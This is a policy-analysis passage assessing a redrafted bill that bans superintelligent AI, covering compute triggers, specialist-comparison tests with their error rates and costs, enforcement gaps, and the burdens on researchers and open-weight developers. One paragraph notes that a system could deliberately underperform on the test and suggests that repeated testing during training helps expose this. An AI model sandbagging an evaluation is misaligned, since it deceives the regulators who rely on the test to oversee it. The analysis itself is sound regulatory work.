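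The provision on updates is adapted from the 2025 Risk Evaluation Act. ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition by rule. According to Congress Docket, Congress would have to approve the new definition. Requiring approval is a sensible check on changes to what the law bans, but it is too slow for replacing a task whose answer has leaked.

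### What the redraft gains

A developer would know before training whether it had to notify the department, and compute alone would never make a system illegal. Systems would be compared with leading specialists, so the word "match" would no longer turn a ban on superintelligence into a ban on human-level AI. Nobody could go to prison for failing to predict a test result. Congress could also have the department test existing models before the law took effect to learn which products it would ban.

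The pass marks give rough error rates if we assume that a system has the same chance of winning every task and that the results are independent. A system that wins half the time, and so is only as good as the best specialist, has less than a 1 percent chance of being classified as superintelligent by luck. A system that wins 60 percent of the time has a 23 percent chance, and one that wins 70 percent has an 82 percent chance, so a first test would miss almost one in five systems at that level. Using 40 tasks per field and a pass mark of 24 would raise the 82 percent chance to about 98 percent.

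If each specialist costs $5,000 a week, the longer test would cost $2.5 million for 100 one-week tasks with five specialists each, and $10 million for 400 tasks. The department could reuse the specialists' results for many systems, provided the tasks stayed secret. A company spending hundreds of millions on training could pay for the test, but the department should cover the cost for universities.

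### What it still misses

Efficient models remain a problem, as Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models suggests. The Secretary could lower the trigger, but each reduction would cover more harmless models. The power to order tests of smaller systems helps only if the department knows about them, and a secret training run spread over several sites would avoid testing altogether.

A system could also deliberately underperform on the test. Testing at several points in training doesn't rule this out, but it makes underperformance harder to hide, especially if pretraining loss keeps falling while test scores don't improve.

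The test measures breadth, so it would allow a system that was superhuman at biology and hacking but ordinary at everything else. That system might be more dangerous than one that slightly outperformed specialists in eight fields, including history and tax law. Lawmakers would need a separate limit for each dangerous ability to cover it. The bill's second definition, about disempowering humanity, would need similar work. An American statute also would not stop a foreign government from training the same system.

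### What it costs legitimate research

Most academic work would stay below the compute trigger, and the modification budget would let students fine-tune an approved model without seeking permission. A specialised system for predicting protein structures is not general-purpose and would fail the test in nearly every field. All of these would be at less legal risk if Congress removed the ban on precursor traits or defined it as carefully as these other provisions.

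Open-weight developers would lose more, because they could not publish a model that a small team could push over the legal line with 10^23 operations, even if the model was useful and safe as released. That much computing costs about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so the clause could stop the release of models that few attackers could convert. A smaller compute budget in the clause would allow more releases but leave less safety margin if someone later discovered methods that need less computing, when nobody could recall the weights.

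Safety researchers would face the hardest restriction, because they could not study a superintelligent system once the department had identified it. The department could license a few secure laboratories to study such systems, much as American drug law lets registered researchers work with schedule I substances. But a company could present ordinary development as safety research to get a licence. The statute would have to bar licensed laboratories from selling what they built or using it to train other systems, and some companies would probably then decide the research was not worth funding.
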